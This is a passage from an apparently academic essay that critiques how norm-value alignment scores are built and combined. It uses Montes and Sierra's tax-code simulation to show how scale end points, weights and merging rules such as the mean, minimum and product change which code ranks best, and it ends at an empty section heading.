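Other grades rest on judgement alone. In their 2018 study, Serramia and colleagues rate how much each norm supports each value, from -1 if the norm totally demotes the value to 1 if it totally promotes it. For example, a norm of wearing dark clothes at a funeral promotes respect. The ends and middle of the scale have descriptions, but it is unclear what distinguishes a rate of 0.5 from 0.4. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when surveys ask how strongly people agree with a statement on a scale from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that going from 5 to 6 is the same increase in strength of opinion as going from 6 to 7. Without evidence that equal differences in rate reflect equal differences in support, it is safest to treat support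 rates as ordinal, apart from the sign, which separates promoting a value from demoting it.

### Turning a ranking of values into utilities

Numbers can also stand for how important the values are. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, start from a society's ranking of its moral values, with no ties, and turn it into utilities that a computer can add. If v₁ is the most preferred value and vₙ the least preferred, the utility of each value is

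u(vᵢ) = 1 + u(vᵢ₊₁) + u(vᵢ₊₂) + … + u(vₙ)

Each value's utility is 1 plus the sum of the utilities of all the values ranked below it, so the utilities are 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling with each step up from the least preferred value. A norm's value support is the sum of the utilities of the values it supports, and the value support of a set of norms is the sum of its norms' value support.

Their example is border control at an airport. One norm lets all passengers cross freely and supports free movement. Four others support safety: all passengers must register their passports, all must fill in a form, only locals must fill it in, or only visitors must. The program cannot choose norms that conflict or duplicate one another. If society ranks free movement above safety, free movement gets 2 and safety gets 1. When values are the only criterion, the best choice is free crossing with either the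 form for locals only or the form for visitors only, which scores 3. Passport registration with one of those two forms scores 2.

Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the sums behave sensibly in two ways. A set of norms improves when a norm is added, and when a norm is replaced with one that has more value support. The utilities also respect the ranking of single values. But any positive numbers in the right order would give the same results in the airport example. If free movement were worth 1.1 or 50 and safety 1, free crossing with a form would still win, because one free-movement norm and one safety norm total more than two safety norms. The proofs require only positive utilities that add up, so they don't justify the ratio of 2 to 1.

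The ratio matters when one norm for a preferred value competes with several norms for a less preferred one. Suppose free crossing also ruled out the two narrower forms, reasonably, since a passenger who has to fill in a form cannot simply walk through. Free crossing alone would then score 2, and so would passport registration plus a form. The tie comes from the formula. With utilities of 3 and 1, free crossing would score higher, and with 1.5 and 1, the two safety norms would. All of these utilities represent the same ranking, and we cannot tell from that ranking whether two safety norms make up for the loss of free movement.

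Adding a value that no candidate norm supports can also change the formula's result. If society adds courtesy and ranks it between free movement and safety, safety still gets 1, courtesy gets 2 and free movement now gets 4. Free crossing then beats the two safety norms by 4 to 2, although the norms are the same and free movement still ranks above safety.

Even an interval scale of importance would not be enough here, because the two sets contain different numbers of norms. Subtracting 0.5 from every utility is admissible on an interval scale, but it gives free crossing 1.5 and the two safety norms 0.5 each, which turns the tie into a win for free crossing. Comparing sums with different numbers of terms requires a zero that is not arbitrary. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues have a plausible one, since a norm that supported no value would score 0, but they would still need evidence for the ratios.

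In the 2018 follow-up, Serramia and colleagues allow the ranking to leave two values unrelated when the authority cannot tell which is preferable or whether they are equal. The formula is similar, except that it replaces the 1 with a random number between 0 and 1 and, for each value, adds only the utilities of the values immediately below it. The random numbers prevent ties but, as Serramia and colleagues acknowledge, leave to chance which of two unrelated values gets the larger utility. One run of the program can therefore favour safety over privacy when nobody has made that judgement, and the next can do the reverse.

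### How strictly to apply the rules

Many statisticians think Stevens's rules are too strict. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue that using scale types to forbid statistical methods does not work in practice. Following the rules often means reducing data to ranks, which loses information, and researchers who break them often get useful results. They cite simulations suggesting that for typical data it makes little difference whether a scale is ordinal or interval. They also point out that some data fit none of the types. Percentages, for example, stop at 0 and 100, so we cannot add an arbitrary constant to them. The same is true of alignment scores, which stop at -1 and 1.

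The most famous objection is a story that Frederic Lord published in 1953. A retired professor sells two-digit football numbers from a vending machine, and the freshman team complains that its numbers are too low. A statistician averages the freshmen's numbers and calculates that an average this low is very unlikely to arise by chance. The professor protests that football numbers are only labels, so averaging them is not allowed. The statistician tells him to draw more samples from the machine. He draws many and finds only two with an average as low as the freshmen's. From these averages he reaches the sensible conclusion that somebody tampered with the machine.

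Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, reply that the numbers are labels for the players, but the conclusion is about the machine. The average of the numbers dispensed measures the machine's bias towards low or high numbers, and they argue that this bias has an interval scale, so the average is legitimate by Stevens's own rules. They add that the test would miss other kinds of tampering. If the sophomores had removed the numbers from 1 to 30 and from 70 to 99, the expected average would not have changed.

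This seems a good reply to Lord, but it does not address Velleman and Wilkinson's point that breaking the rules often works. Stevens had conceded in 1946 that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, and that averaging them, though strictly "illegal", often led to fruitful results. He did not want to outlaw the practice, but he warned that such averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

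Adams, Fagot and Robinson take a middle position in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics*, proposing that whether a statistic is appropriate depends on the statements people make with it. *Measured Inference* attributes a similar view to Marcus-Roberts and Roberts, who place no restrictions on which statistics we may calculate but hold that only meaningful hypotheses are of scientific interest. On this view, anyone may average ordinal equality grades and truthfully report that they average 0.55. But the claim that one tax code serves equality better than another is about the tax codes, not just the grades, so it needs to hold under every assignment of numbers that represents the evidence equally well.

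The appeal to fruitful results is also weaker for alignment scores than for psychological tests. If an ability test averages ordinal items, we can check whether the average predicts how people do in their studies or jobs, and a good prediction is some reason to trust the average. It is much harder to say what an alignment score should predict. One candidate is the considered judgement of people who have lived under the norms, but Barez and Torr say that nobody has tested their version of the model on real cases. Until somebody does, an easy precaution is to recode the grades in several ways that preserve their order and check whether the same norm still scores highest.

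## Normalising, weighting and combining several values

Suppose the equality and fairness grades in Montes and Sierra's tax simulation both passed the tests for an interval scale, so that equal steps on each scale stood for equal improvements in that value. We would still not know how a step on one scale compares with a step on the other. Any rule that merges the two grades determines that comparison, whether or not the designer has thought about it. We can see how in this simulation because its scores can be translated back into wealth gaps and numbers of evaders.

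### Four tax codes and how the search found them

Montes and Sierra search for a good tax code with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on breeding. It starts with 100 random codes. The program simulates each code 500 times, for ten rounds of collecting and redistributing taxes, and scores the code by the average grade of the final states. To choose each parent, it draws two codes at random and keeps the one with the higher score. It then blends the tax rates and other settings of pairs of parents into new codes. The five best codes of each generation carry over unchanged. The search ends when a code scores above 0.9, when 50 generations bring no improvement, or after 500 generations.

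The equality code (0.95) and the fairness code (0.93) both passed the 0.9 threshold, so they are the best codes the search had found when it stopped, though better ones may exist.

Besides the searches for equality, fairness and the merged score, a fourth search maximised the lower of the equality and fairness scores. Montes and Sierra call two values compatible to degree d under a code if the code scores at least d on each, so this search looks for the code under which equality and fairness are most compatible. The result is labelled the compatibility code in the table. The last two columns come from inverting the grading formulas.

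| Tax code | Equality | Fairness | Average Gini index | Evaders in the poorest fifth, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality code | 0.95 | -0.28 | 0.025 | 3.6 |
| Fairness code | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 9.65 |
| Merged-score code | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.145 | 9.4 |
| Compatibility code | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 8.7 |

The equality code takes between 20% and 35% of everyone's wealth each round and gives all five groups similar shares of the fund, so the rich pay in more than they get back. The fairness code taxes the two richest groups, where evaders who escape detection end up, at 72% and 66%, but it catches and fines evaders hardly more than the equality code does. It sends the largest share of the fund to the middle group. It takes only 1% from the poorest group and gives that group only 2% of the fund, so anybody who falls into it stays there.

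Montes and Sierra acknowledge that the fairness code also impoverishes many law-abiding agents. The poorest group has 40 members and only ten agents are evaders, so at least 30 of those who stay in that group have paid all their taxes. They do not affect the fairness score, and they affect the equality score only through the Gini index. Combining the two scores therefore cannot show that the code impoverishes law-abiding agents.

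Montes and Sierra also measure how much each norm contributes to a code's score, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A norm's credit is its average contribution over all the orders in which the norms could come into force, starting from the untaxed society. In the equality code, the tax rates have a credit of 0.50 out of a total improvement of 0.61. In the merged-score code, their credit is 0.00, and the other three norms have between 0.25 and 0.31 each. The tax rates can still affect the merged score, because Montes and Sierra found that adding a norm to part of this code sometimes lowers its score, so a norm can help in some combinations, hurt in others and average out to zero. The 0.00 may also be slightly off, since the credits should add up to the full improvement of 0.88 but the published ones add up to 0.83.

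### Three rules, three verdicts

The plain mean, the minimum and the product are simple ways to combine the two scores. Montes and Sierra report the product figures used here.

| Tax code | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality code | 0.335 | -0.28 | -0.26 |
| Fairness code | 0.765 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Merged-score code | 0.795 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Compatibility code | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

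The merged-score code comes first under the mean and the product, and the compatibility code comes first under the minimum. The fairness code ranks above the compatibility code under the mean, below it under the minimum, and level with it under the product.

The rules give different results because they allow different trade-offs. Under the mean, a gain of 0.01 in equality always makes up for a loss of 0.01 in fairness, whatever the scores are. Under the product, the trade-off depends on which score is lower. At the fairness code's scores of 0.60 for equality and 0.93 for fairness, a rise of about 0.0065 in equality makes up for a loss of 0.01 in fairness. For a code with 0.90 on equality and 0.30 on fairness, making up for the same loss would take a rise of about 0.03. Under the minimum, no gain on the higher score makes up for any loss on the lower one.

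Negative scores need separate treatment because the product behaves oddly with them. Even with positive scores, the product is not on the same scale as the scores being combined. The compatibility code, for example, gets 0.74 on both values but 0.56 overall. The product therefore fails Osman and d'Inverno's requirement that combining equal scores should return that same score, which the mean and the minimum both satisfy. It would be a mistake to compare a merged score of 0.56 with an equality score of 0.60 and conclude that a code does about as well overall as it does on equality.

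Each reported product is also an average of the products from the simulated runs, not the product of the averages. For the merged-score code, multiplying the averages, 0.71 and 0.88, gives 0.62, but the reported product is 0.66. The average of the products is higher than the product of the averages when runs that do well on one value also tend to do well on the other.

### Moving one end of a scale

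On the equality scale, -1 means a Gini index of 1, where one agent owns everything. The simulated society never comes close to this under any of the four codes. It starts with a Gini index of about one third and ends, on average, at 0.20 or less. A designer could reasonably set -1 at the worst outcome anyone seriously expects, such as a Gini index of 0.5. A score of 1 would still mean perfect equality, and each new equality score would be double the old score, minus 1.

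This renumbering is admissible on an interval scale, so it loses no information about equality. It changes the fairness code's equality score from 0.60 to 0.20 and the compatibility code's from 0.74 to 0.48. Their fairness scores stay at 0.93 and 0.74. The compatibility code now has the higher mean, 0.61 compared with 0.565 for the fairness code.

It is hard to see what could make one of these end points the correct one. The original scale covers every possible distribution of wealth, whereas a society with a Gini index above 0.5 would fall below the bottom of the new one. The new scale uses more of its range for outcomes that actually occur. Welsch surveys environmental indices in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* and concludes that the choice of such reference points is always partly arbitrary.

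Taking the end points from the data is worse. A common method gives the best option on each value a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. If we apply it to the four tax codes, the mean is 0.62 for the compatibility code and 0.50 for the fairness code. If we then drop the equality code, perhaps because nobody would vote for it, both means become 0.50. The compatibility code's lead therefore depended on the equality code being in the list. Welsch raises the same problem for indices that follow a country over time, since each new year of data can change the largest and smallest values.

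### Weights as exchange rates

Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, called a fixed scale necessary for comparing alignment with different values. That may be so, but giving scores the same range does not by itself give them a common unit.

One point of equality is a change of 0.5 in the Gini index, and one point of fairness is five of the ten evaders moving into or out of the poorest fifth. Under the plain mean, one more evader in the poorest fifth is therefore worth a rise of 0.1 in the index. With the new end point, a point of equality is a change of 0.25, and one evader is worth a rise of 0.05.

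The fairness code puts about one more evader in the poorest fifth than the compatibility code does (9.65 against 8.7), but its Gini index is 0.07 higher. It is the better code only if putting one more evader there is worth more than about 0.074 on the Gini index. The original scale sets that value at 0.1 and the new one at 0.05, so the original favours the fairness code and the new one favours the compatibility code. Choosing between the scales therefore means deciding how much inequality to accept in order to put one more tax evader in the poorest fifth.

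Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls an exchange rate of this kind a value trade-off. In a weighted sum, the weights are value trade-offs. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, show this for the indices that international organisations use to rank countries. If an index is a weighted sum, the amount of one variable that makes up for losing a unit of another equals the ratio of their weights everywhere on the scale.

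They point out that index builders usually treat a weight as a measure of significance rather than a trade-off. Official advice at the time was to give more significant components greater weight. But a variable's significance, in this sense, doesn't depend on its units, whereas a trade-off changes whenever the units or the range change.

Munda and Nardo give an example with gross domestic product (GDP) and the percentage of species under protection. Suppose we decide that one percentage point of protected species is worth €100 million of GDP. The largest economy in their example has a GDP of €100 billion, so if we normalise by dividing by the highest GDP, €100 million becomes 0.001. If the index uses GDP per person instead, €100 million in a country of a million people is €100 each. The highest GDP per person is €32,000, so the same sum becomes about 0.003. To keep the same trade-off, the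 weight on GDP has to fall to about a third of what it was, but somebody who set the weights by importance would have no reason to change them.

They recommend deriving weights directly from trade-offs, a method they trace to the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. The method would apply to the tax codes as follows.

1. Describe to a legislator a society with a Gini index of 0.20 and nine of the ten evaders in the poorest fifth.
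2. Ask her to imagine that the tenth evader joins them, and how far the Gini index could rise before she would rather have the first society back.
3. Suppose she answers 0.25. On the original scales, she has accepted a loss of 0.10 in equality for a gain of 0.20 in fairness. Equality must therefore have twice the weight of fairness.
4. On the scale with the new end point, the same answer is a loss of 0.20 for a gain of 0.20, so the weights must be equal.

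The two sets of weights differ, but they rank the codes identically, with the compatibility code ahead of the fairness code. If we stretch a scale by some factor, we have to divide its weight by the same factor to keep the same ranking. The choice of end points then does no harm. It does harm when we choose the end points first and then use equal weights, or weights that somebody chose without looking at the end points.

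With more than two values, the method needs one fewer such answer than there are values. Munda and Nardo say the method is much harder than asking for importance weights, which is probably why few people use it. It also requires scores that are known with certainty and measured on at least an interval scale.

The evidence is that people mostly do not adjust their importance weights to the range of outcomes without being asked to. In two experiments, Fischer (1995) found that the importance weights people stated directly did not change with the range, although in theory a wider range should get more weight. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports experiments in which people did adjust their judgements to the range, but by less than the theory requires. The shortfall was larger when people stated ratios directly than when the researchers used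 a regression procedure.

These experiments were not about taxes or moral values, but they suggest that many citizens, if asked how important equality and fairness are, would probably give the same answer whether the bottom of the equality scale was a Gini index of 1 or 0.5. The designer's choice of end point would then decide which tax code scored highest, even though the designer had consulted everybody about the weights.

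### What each rule needs to compare

Economists have studied the closely related problem of ranking social policies when all we have is a number for each person's welfare under each policy. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, showed that we can understand principles of social evaluation as limits on the information we may use to make a judgement. The same reasoning applies if we replace people with values and welfare with alignment scores.

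The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison that such numbers might support. Translated from people to values, they are:

- Level: the equality of one tax code is at least as good as the fairness of another.
- Unit: the gain in equality from one change is, say, twice the gain in fairness from another.
- Zero: a tax code is above, at or below the neutral point on a value.

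Rules for combining values differ in the comparisons they require. A rule's ranking is meaningful, in the measurement-theory sense, if it stays the same under every renumbering of the scores that preserves the comparisons we are entitled to make.

| Rule | Comparison it needs across values | Renumberings that never change its ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Units | Add any constant to each scale, and multiply all scales by the same positive number |
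| Minimum | Levels | Apply the same increasing function to all scales |
| Product of positive scores | Neither units nor levels, but each scale needs a zero that is not arbitrary | Multiply each scale by its own positive number |

As the table shows, the mean changed when we moved the end point of the equality scale because this halved the unit of equality but left the unit of fairness unchanged.

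Ranking the codes by their minimum scores gave the same result after that change, but the result depends on the levels of the scores. Suppose a designer decided that a Gini index of 0.20 is enough equality and gave full marks to every code that achieves it. The fairness code and the compatibility code would both score 1 on equality. Their minimum scores would be 0.93 and 0.74, so the fairness code would win.

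The product depends on where each scale puts its zero. Montes and Sierra say that they chose bounds of -1 and 1 for convenience. With bounds of 0 and 1 for both values, the fairness code would average 0.80 and 0.965, and the compatibility code would average 0.87 on each. The product would be 0.77 for the fairness code and 0.76 for the compatibility code, so the fairness code would narrowly win instead of tying. With bounds of -1 and 1, the zeros fall at a Gini index of 0.5 and at half of the evaders being in the poorest fifth. These are the middles of the two ranges, not natural zeros like the absence of mass on a scale of weight.

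The same dependence affects how we describe the codes. Montes and Sierra remark that the compatibility code promotes both values equally, although they had not built this into the search. This comparison of levels implies that a Gini index of 0.13 is as good for equality as having 8.7 of the ten evaders in the poorest fifth is for fairness. With the new end point, the scores are 0.48 and 0.74, and the code no longer looks balanced. A search that maximises the lower score tends to end where the two scores are equal anyway, because it can usually raise the lower score by giving up some of the higher one. A search on the new scale would have stopped at a different code, which would probably have looked balanced too.

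Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, review a theorem that follows from work by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. Suppose that each person's welfare has its own interval scale, which we may shift and stretch separately from everybody else's. Then a ranking that respects unanimous improvements and doesn't jump when the numbers change slightly must follow one person's welfare and ignore everyone else's. Similarly, if we can't compare values with each other at all, a ranking of the tax codes that meets the same conditions must go by equality alone or by fairness alone.

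Suppose we judge codes by two values, fairness and equality, and prefer the merged-score code to the fairness code, accepting a loss of 0.05 in fairness for a gain of 0.11 in equality. Moving from the merged-score code to the equality code would gain 0.24 in equality but lose 1.16 in fairness. If we may renumber the two scales separately, we can stretch and shift each one so that the first pair of codes gets exactly the numbers of the second pair. The ranking must not depend on the renumbering, so we also have to prefer the equality code to the merged-score code. By the same argument, any gain in equality would outweigh any loss in fairness, whatever their sizes.

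Hardly anyone would accept this. So anyone who thinks it is reasonable to prefer the merged-score code to both the equality code and the fairness code must either accept that the two values can be compared in some way or give up one of the theorem's other assumptions. Philosophers who believe that some options are unranked would first reject the assumption that the ranking is complete.

If we can compare levels but not differences, we gain only a few ways to combine values. According to Blackorby and Bossert, if we also treat everybody alike, the ranking must follow whoever occupies a fixed position, such as the worst-off or best-off person. With two values, this leaves only the minimum and the maximum. Treating everybody alike is a good principle for people, but it is much less obvious for values, since caring more about fairness than equality is not unfair to equality.

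Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, applied the same approach to environmental quality indices, which combine data on pollutants rather than people, and did not require the pollutants to be treated equally. Their results support a weighted arithmetic mean if the variables share a unit. If each variable has its own unit but a natural zero, as masses do, they support a geometric mean, which multiplies the variables and then takes a root.

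Welsch illustrates the difference with Dutch figures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, and phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean falls from 258 to 255, which suggests the environment improved. We could equally well express the phosphorus as the amount of nitrogen with the same effect, which is ten times larger. The arithmetic mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650, which suggests the environment got worse. The geometric mean falls in both cases, from 253.5 to 249.0 and from 801.6 to 787.4.

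The United Nations' Human Development Index moved from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, list advantages of the geometric mean, including that it is more robust to rescaling and penalises uneven results across the components. The robustness holds only for changes of unit. Many indices normalise each variable by subtracting its minimum, which moves the zero, and the geometric mean is not robust to that.

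This limits how far the geometric mean's success transfers to alignment scores. A Gini index and a count of evaders both have a natural zero, but a rating of how strongly a norm promotes respect, on a scale from -1 to 1, has at best a neutral point, which raters may place differently. Ebert and Welsch's results imply that no index can meaningfully combine a variable that has a natural zero with one that has only an interval scale, unless it ignores one of them. Welsch's example is water quality indices that combine temperature with amounts of pollutants. An alignment score that merged the Gini index with people's ratings of respect would have the same defect without further evidence about how the two compare.

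Merging scores over people as well as over values adds a further requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when each person's welfare has several dimensions, a satisfactory rule requires comparisons both across people and across dimensions.

### The case for normalising

None of this is a reason to stop normalising, because adding raw scores also sets an exchange rate, one that depends on whatever units the data happened to use, like the minutes and litres of fuel in the driver's choice between the city route and the highway. A designer who states the end points has at least chosen them on purpose.

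The end points and the merging rule are also public. Montes and Sierra publish their formulas, and without them we could not calculate that their scales imply a rate of 0.1 on the Gini index per evader under a plain mean. If a committee had weighed equality against fairness in private and announced only its favourite tax code, we could not have checked how it traded one against the other.

Once a rate is explicit, we can test it by asking the people who will live under the code whether they would accept the exchange. We can also ask the same question at another point on the scale. If the legislator would accept a rise of 0.05 in the Gini index for the tenth evader but a rise of 0.15 for the first, then no weighted mean of these grades fits her judgements, and we should change the grades or the rule. She might also give a different rate each time we ask, which would be useful to know.

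Finally, a designer can revise the choices. Montes and Sierra intend their credit and compatibility figures for this purpose. They expect designers to look at the results, reconsider the norms and grading functions, and rerun the search until they are satisfied. A designer might keep adjusting the scales until the preferred code wins, but if the formulas are published, other people can see this.

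When there is no agreed way to compare the variables, Welsch suggests calculating many indices with different normalisations and merging rules, and reporting how often each option comes out ahead. The table below does this on a small scale for the fairness code and the compatibility code, with the fairness code's score first in each cell. Except for the reported figures in the first row, the products are calculated by multiplying the average scores.

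| Scales | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.765 and 0.74 | 0.60 and 0.74 | 0.56 and 0.56 |
| Equality scale starts at a Gini index of 0.5 | 0.565 and 0.61 | 0.20 and 0.48 | 0.19 and 0.36 |
| Both scales run from 0 to 1 | 0.88 and 0.87 | 0.80 and 0.87 | 0.77 and 0.76 |

The compatibility code wins five times, the fairness code wins three times, and they tie once. Welsch says that such a count gives a sort of likelihood that one situation is better than another, but this seems too generous. Under both the mean and the minimum, the first and third rows must give the same winner, because going from one row to the other changes both scales in the same way. We could also produce almost any proportion by adding more rows of one kind. The table does show that the comparison between these two codes depends on choices that the simulation cannot settle.

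The merged-score code beats the fairness code in all nine cells, and a unanimous result is more informative than a mixed one. This result narrows the disagreement without settling it, since a designer who gave full marks for any Gini index of 0.20 or less would still prefer the fairness code. The fairness code's Gini index is 0.055 higher, and in return it puts an average of 0.25 more evaders into the poorest fifth. Anyone who defends the fairness code on these two values has to argue that this is a good exchange, or that inequality no longer matters below a certain point.

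## Conditions under which values can be added

When a legislator's exchange rate between equality and fairness varies along the scale, no weighted mean of Montes and Sierra's grades fits her judgements. This counts against those grades, but perhaps not against addition. The strongest defence of addition is that equality and fairness do not need a common scale beforehand. If the legislator's trade-offs are consistent, we can use them to construct a scale for each value so that the sum of the two ranks societies as she does.

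### A scale built from trade-offs

In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making), Bouyssou and Pirlot explain the idea with the example of a consultant choosing an office. Suppose that raising the share of his clients who live near the office from 70% to 78% would just make up for a commute five minutes longer, and that raising it from 78% to 88% would do the same. The two increases are then worth the same to him, because each makes up for the same loss. Bouyssou and Pirlot compare this with measuring a plank by laying copies of a standard rod end to end, with the five minutes of commuting as the rod.

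The general theory of this procedure is additive conjoint measurement. It starts with only a ranking of combinations, such as pairings of a Gini index with a number of impoverished evaders. It then gives conditions under which each value has a function such that adding the functions reproduces the ranking. Gérard Debreu published a version in 1960 to show economists how to get an interval scale of utility from indifference curves. Duncan Luce and John Tukey independently published another in 1964. According to Luce and Suppes, the 1964 version did perhaps more than anything else to persuade psychologists that they could measure things that can't be physically combined, as rods can be by laying them end to end.

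For the legislator, the procedure might go as follows.

1. Start from a society with a Gini index of 0.40 and four of the ten evaders in the poorest fifth. Count both as worth 0, and let the fifth evader's arrival in the poorest fifth be worth 1.
2. Ask her which Gini index, with four evaders there, would be exactly as good as 0.40 with five. Suppose she says 0.36. The step from 0.40 to 0.36 is then also worth 1.
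3. Repeat the question from the new point. Suppose she finds 0.30 with four evaders as good as 0.36 with five, and 0.20 with four as good as 0.30 with five.
4. Now use the step from 0.40 to 0.36 to measure evaders. Suppose she finds seven evaders at 0.40 as good as five at 0.36, and ten at 0.40 as good as seven at 0.36.

Her answers give two scales in the same unit.

| Worth | Gini index | Evaders in the poorest fifth, out of 10 |
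|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 10 |

She can also use the scales to rank societies she has never compared. A Gini index of 0.20 with five evaders is worth 3 + 1 = 4, and one of 0.40 with all ten evaders is worth 0 + 3 = 3, so she should prefer the more equal society. The plain mean of Montes and Sierra's grades gives the less equal society the higher score, 0.60 against 0.30. No weights would make their grades fit all her answers, because the fifth evader is worth 0.04 on the Gini index at one point, 0.06 at the next and 0.10 at the one after.

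We can add any constant to either scale and multiply both by the same positive number. Rescaling only one would break the tie between 0.36 with four evaders and 0.40 with five. Her answers therefore supply the comparison of units that a plain mean needs.

However, the scales summarise the legislator's trade-offs, so they cannot justify them. A colleague who gave different answers would get different scales, and conjoint measurement does not determine which are right. It also does not show that equality and fairness have a common measure independent of anyone's willingness to trade one for the other. A designer who only wants to act on the legislator's behalf may not need such a measure. But Montes and Sierra did not derive their grades from anyone's trade-offs, so although this defence shows how adding grades could be justified, it does not yet justify their published scores.

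### What the ranking must be like

The procedure works only if the ranking of combinations meets certain conditions, or axioms. For two values they are, in plain words:

- Completeness and transitivity: her ranking of societies is an ordering, with ties allowed but no gaps.
- Independence: if one Gini index is better than another when five evaders are in the poorest fifth, it is better whatever their number, and the same holds with the two values exchanged.
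- Double cancellation: if two trade-offs overlap, the parts left over after removing the overlap must also balance.
- Solvability: within the range of the scales, a question such as "which Gini index would be just as good?" has an answer.
- The Archimedean condition: however large one improvement is, enough repetitions of a smaller one eventually exceed it.

Double cancellation is the least familiar condition, but her answers already provide a test of it. She finds both 0.30 with four evaders and 0.40 with seven as good as 0.36 with five. The improvement in equality from 0.40 to 0.30 therefore balances the increase from four evaders to seven. She also said that the improvement from 0.40 to 0.36 balances the increase from four to five. If values add, we can subtract the smaller trade-off from the larger, so the improvement from 0.36 to 0.30 must balance the increase from five to seven. No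 numbers can represent her ranking as a sum unless she finds 0.30 with five evaders exactly as good as 0.36 with seven.

Luce and Suppes call this version, which uses only judgements of "equally good", the Thomsen condition. The version that uses "at least as good" instead is necessary for any additive representation with two factors, as *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) notes for people who care about their own interests and those of one other person.

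Independence alone would not guarantee that values can be added. Suppose we plot how good a society is against its equality, with a separate curve for each level of fairness. Independence requires only that the curves do not cross, but additivity also requires that we can make them parallel by stretching the axes, which is not always possible. Luce and Suppes report that with three or more values, the Thomsen condition follows from a suitably general form of independence, so we need not assume it.

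Solvability requires enough intermediate levels. The Gini index has them, but the number of evaders must be whole, and the legislator might have said that six evaders were too few and seven too many. Economists usually assume instead that the ranking is continuous, so that small changes in a society never cause a jump in how good it is. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) shows that continuity and a restricted form of solvability are equivalent for complete and transitive rankings that meet a few technical conditions.

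When there are few levels, the numbers may not be unique. Bouyssou and Pirlot show this with five rods that we can compare singly and in some pairs. Lengths of 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 fit all the comparisons, and so do lengths of 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. But the second and third rods together are as long as the first and fourth together in the first set (35 each), and longer in the second (33 against 32). Similarly, a legislator who has only ranked Montes and Sierra's four tax codes has told us very little about the scales. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* examines when a finite set of combinations does determine the scales.

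### Sums, products and the desire for balance

Bouyssou and Pirlot consider the objection that adding is an arbitrary and restrictive choice. They reply that we choose the value functions so that adding works, and could just as well choose them so that multiplying works. If a sum represents a ranking, so does the exponential of that sum, which is a product.

Montes and Sierra multiply a grade for equality by a grade for fairness. When both grades are positive, the logarithm of the product is the sum of the grades' logarithms, so their rule ranks states by a sum. Each doubling of a grade adds the same amount to this sum, so a rise in equality from 0.2 to 0.4 makes up for a fall in fairness from 0.8 to 0.4. Whether values are additive therefore depends on the ranking of states, not on whether the formula contains a plus sign.

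A desire for balance can be consistent with adding values, though people often take it as evidence against adding. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe someone who prefers three pairs of pants and no jackets to three jackets and no pants, but also prefers three of each to six pairs of pants. No sum that gives every pair of pants one fixed value and every jacket another fits both preferences. But a sum does fit if three pairs of pants are worth 5 to her, six pairs are worth 6, and three jackets are worth 4, since 5 is more than 4 and 5 + 4 is more than 6. This works because the second three pairs of pants are worth less than the first three.

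No choice of scales turns the minimum into a sum. Two states that both score 0.2 on fairness tie even if one scores 0.5 on equality and the other 0.9, because the lower grade is 0.2 in both. If a sum represented this ranking, the two equality grades would have to add the same amount, so the states would tie at every level of fairness. But if both score 0.9 on fairness, they don't tie, because their minimums are 0.5 and 0.9.

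Multiplying grades and adding their logarithms rank any two states the same way, but Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that the two forms stop being equivalent when we use the numbers to calculate averages over chances. An alignment score is such an average, taken over simulated runs. Suppose one tax code always ends with both grades at 0.7, while another ends with both at 0.9 in half the runs and both at 0.5 in the other half. The products average 0.49 for the steady code and 0.53 for the variable one, so the variable code scores higher. The sums of logarithms average -0.71 and -0.80, so the steady code scores higher.

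### Where the product rule fails

Under Montes and Sierra's rule, raising one grade can lower the merged score when the grades have opposite signs. If fairness is at -0.28, as it is under the equality code, an equality grade of 0.95 gives a merged score of about -0.27, while a neutral equality grade of 0 gives 0, so more equality makes the score worse. If fairness is at +0.28, the same two equality grades give 0.27 and 0, so more equality improves it. The ranking of equality grades therefore depends on the level of fairness, which violates independence.

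Their own results show this problem. Before any tax, the society scores 0.34 on equality and -0.59 on fairness, and its merged score is -0.22. The equality code scores 0.95 and -0.28, which is better on both values, but its merged score is -0.26. By merged score, the untaxed society ranks higher than one with a tax code that improves both of the things the designers care about.

Montes and Sierra's exception for two negative grades does not fix this defect. The defect has little or no effect on the score of their best merged-score code, because that code scores high on both values. But the search compares candidate codes in pairs, and between two codes that leave most evaders comfortable and have the same fairness grade, it would tend to keep the less equal one. A weighted mean with positive weights cannot favor the less equal code in such a pair, and neither can a product of grades that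 run from 0 to 1, although a grade of 0 on either value would make the other irrelevant to the product.

Montes and Sierra multiply the two values because they want both promoted at once, and the untaxed society does worse than the equality code by that standard too. Someone could coherently defend the rule on a different ground, that equality is bad when it lifts tax evaders to everyone else's level.

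### Values that complement each other

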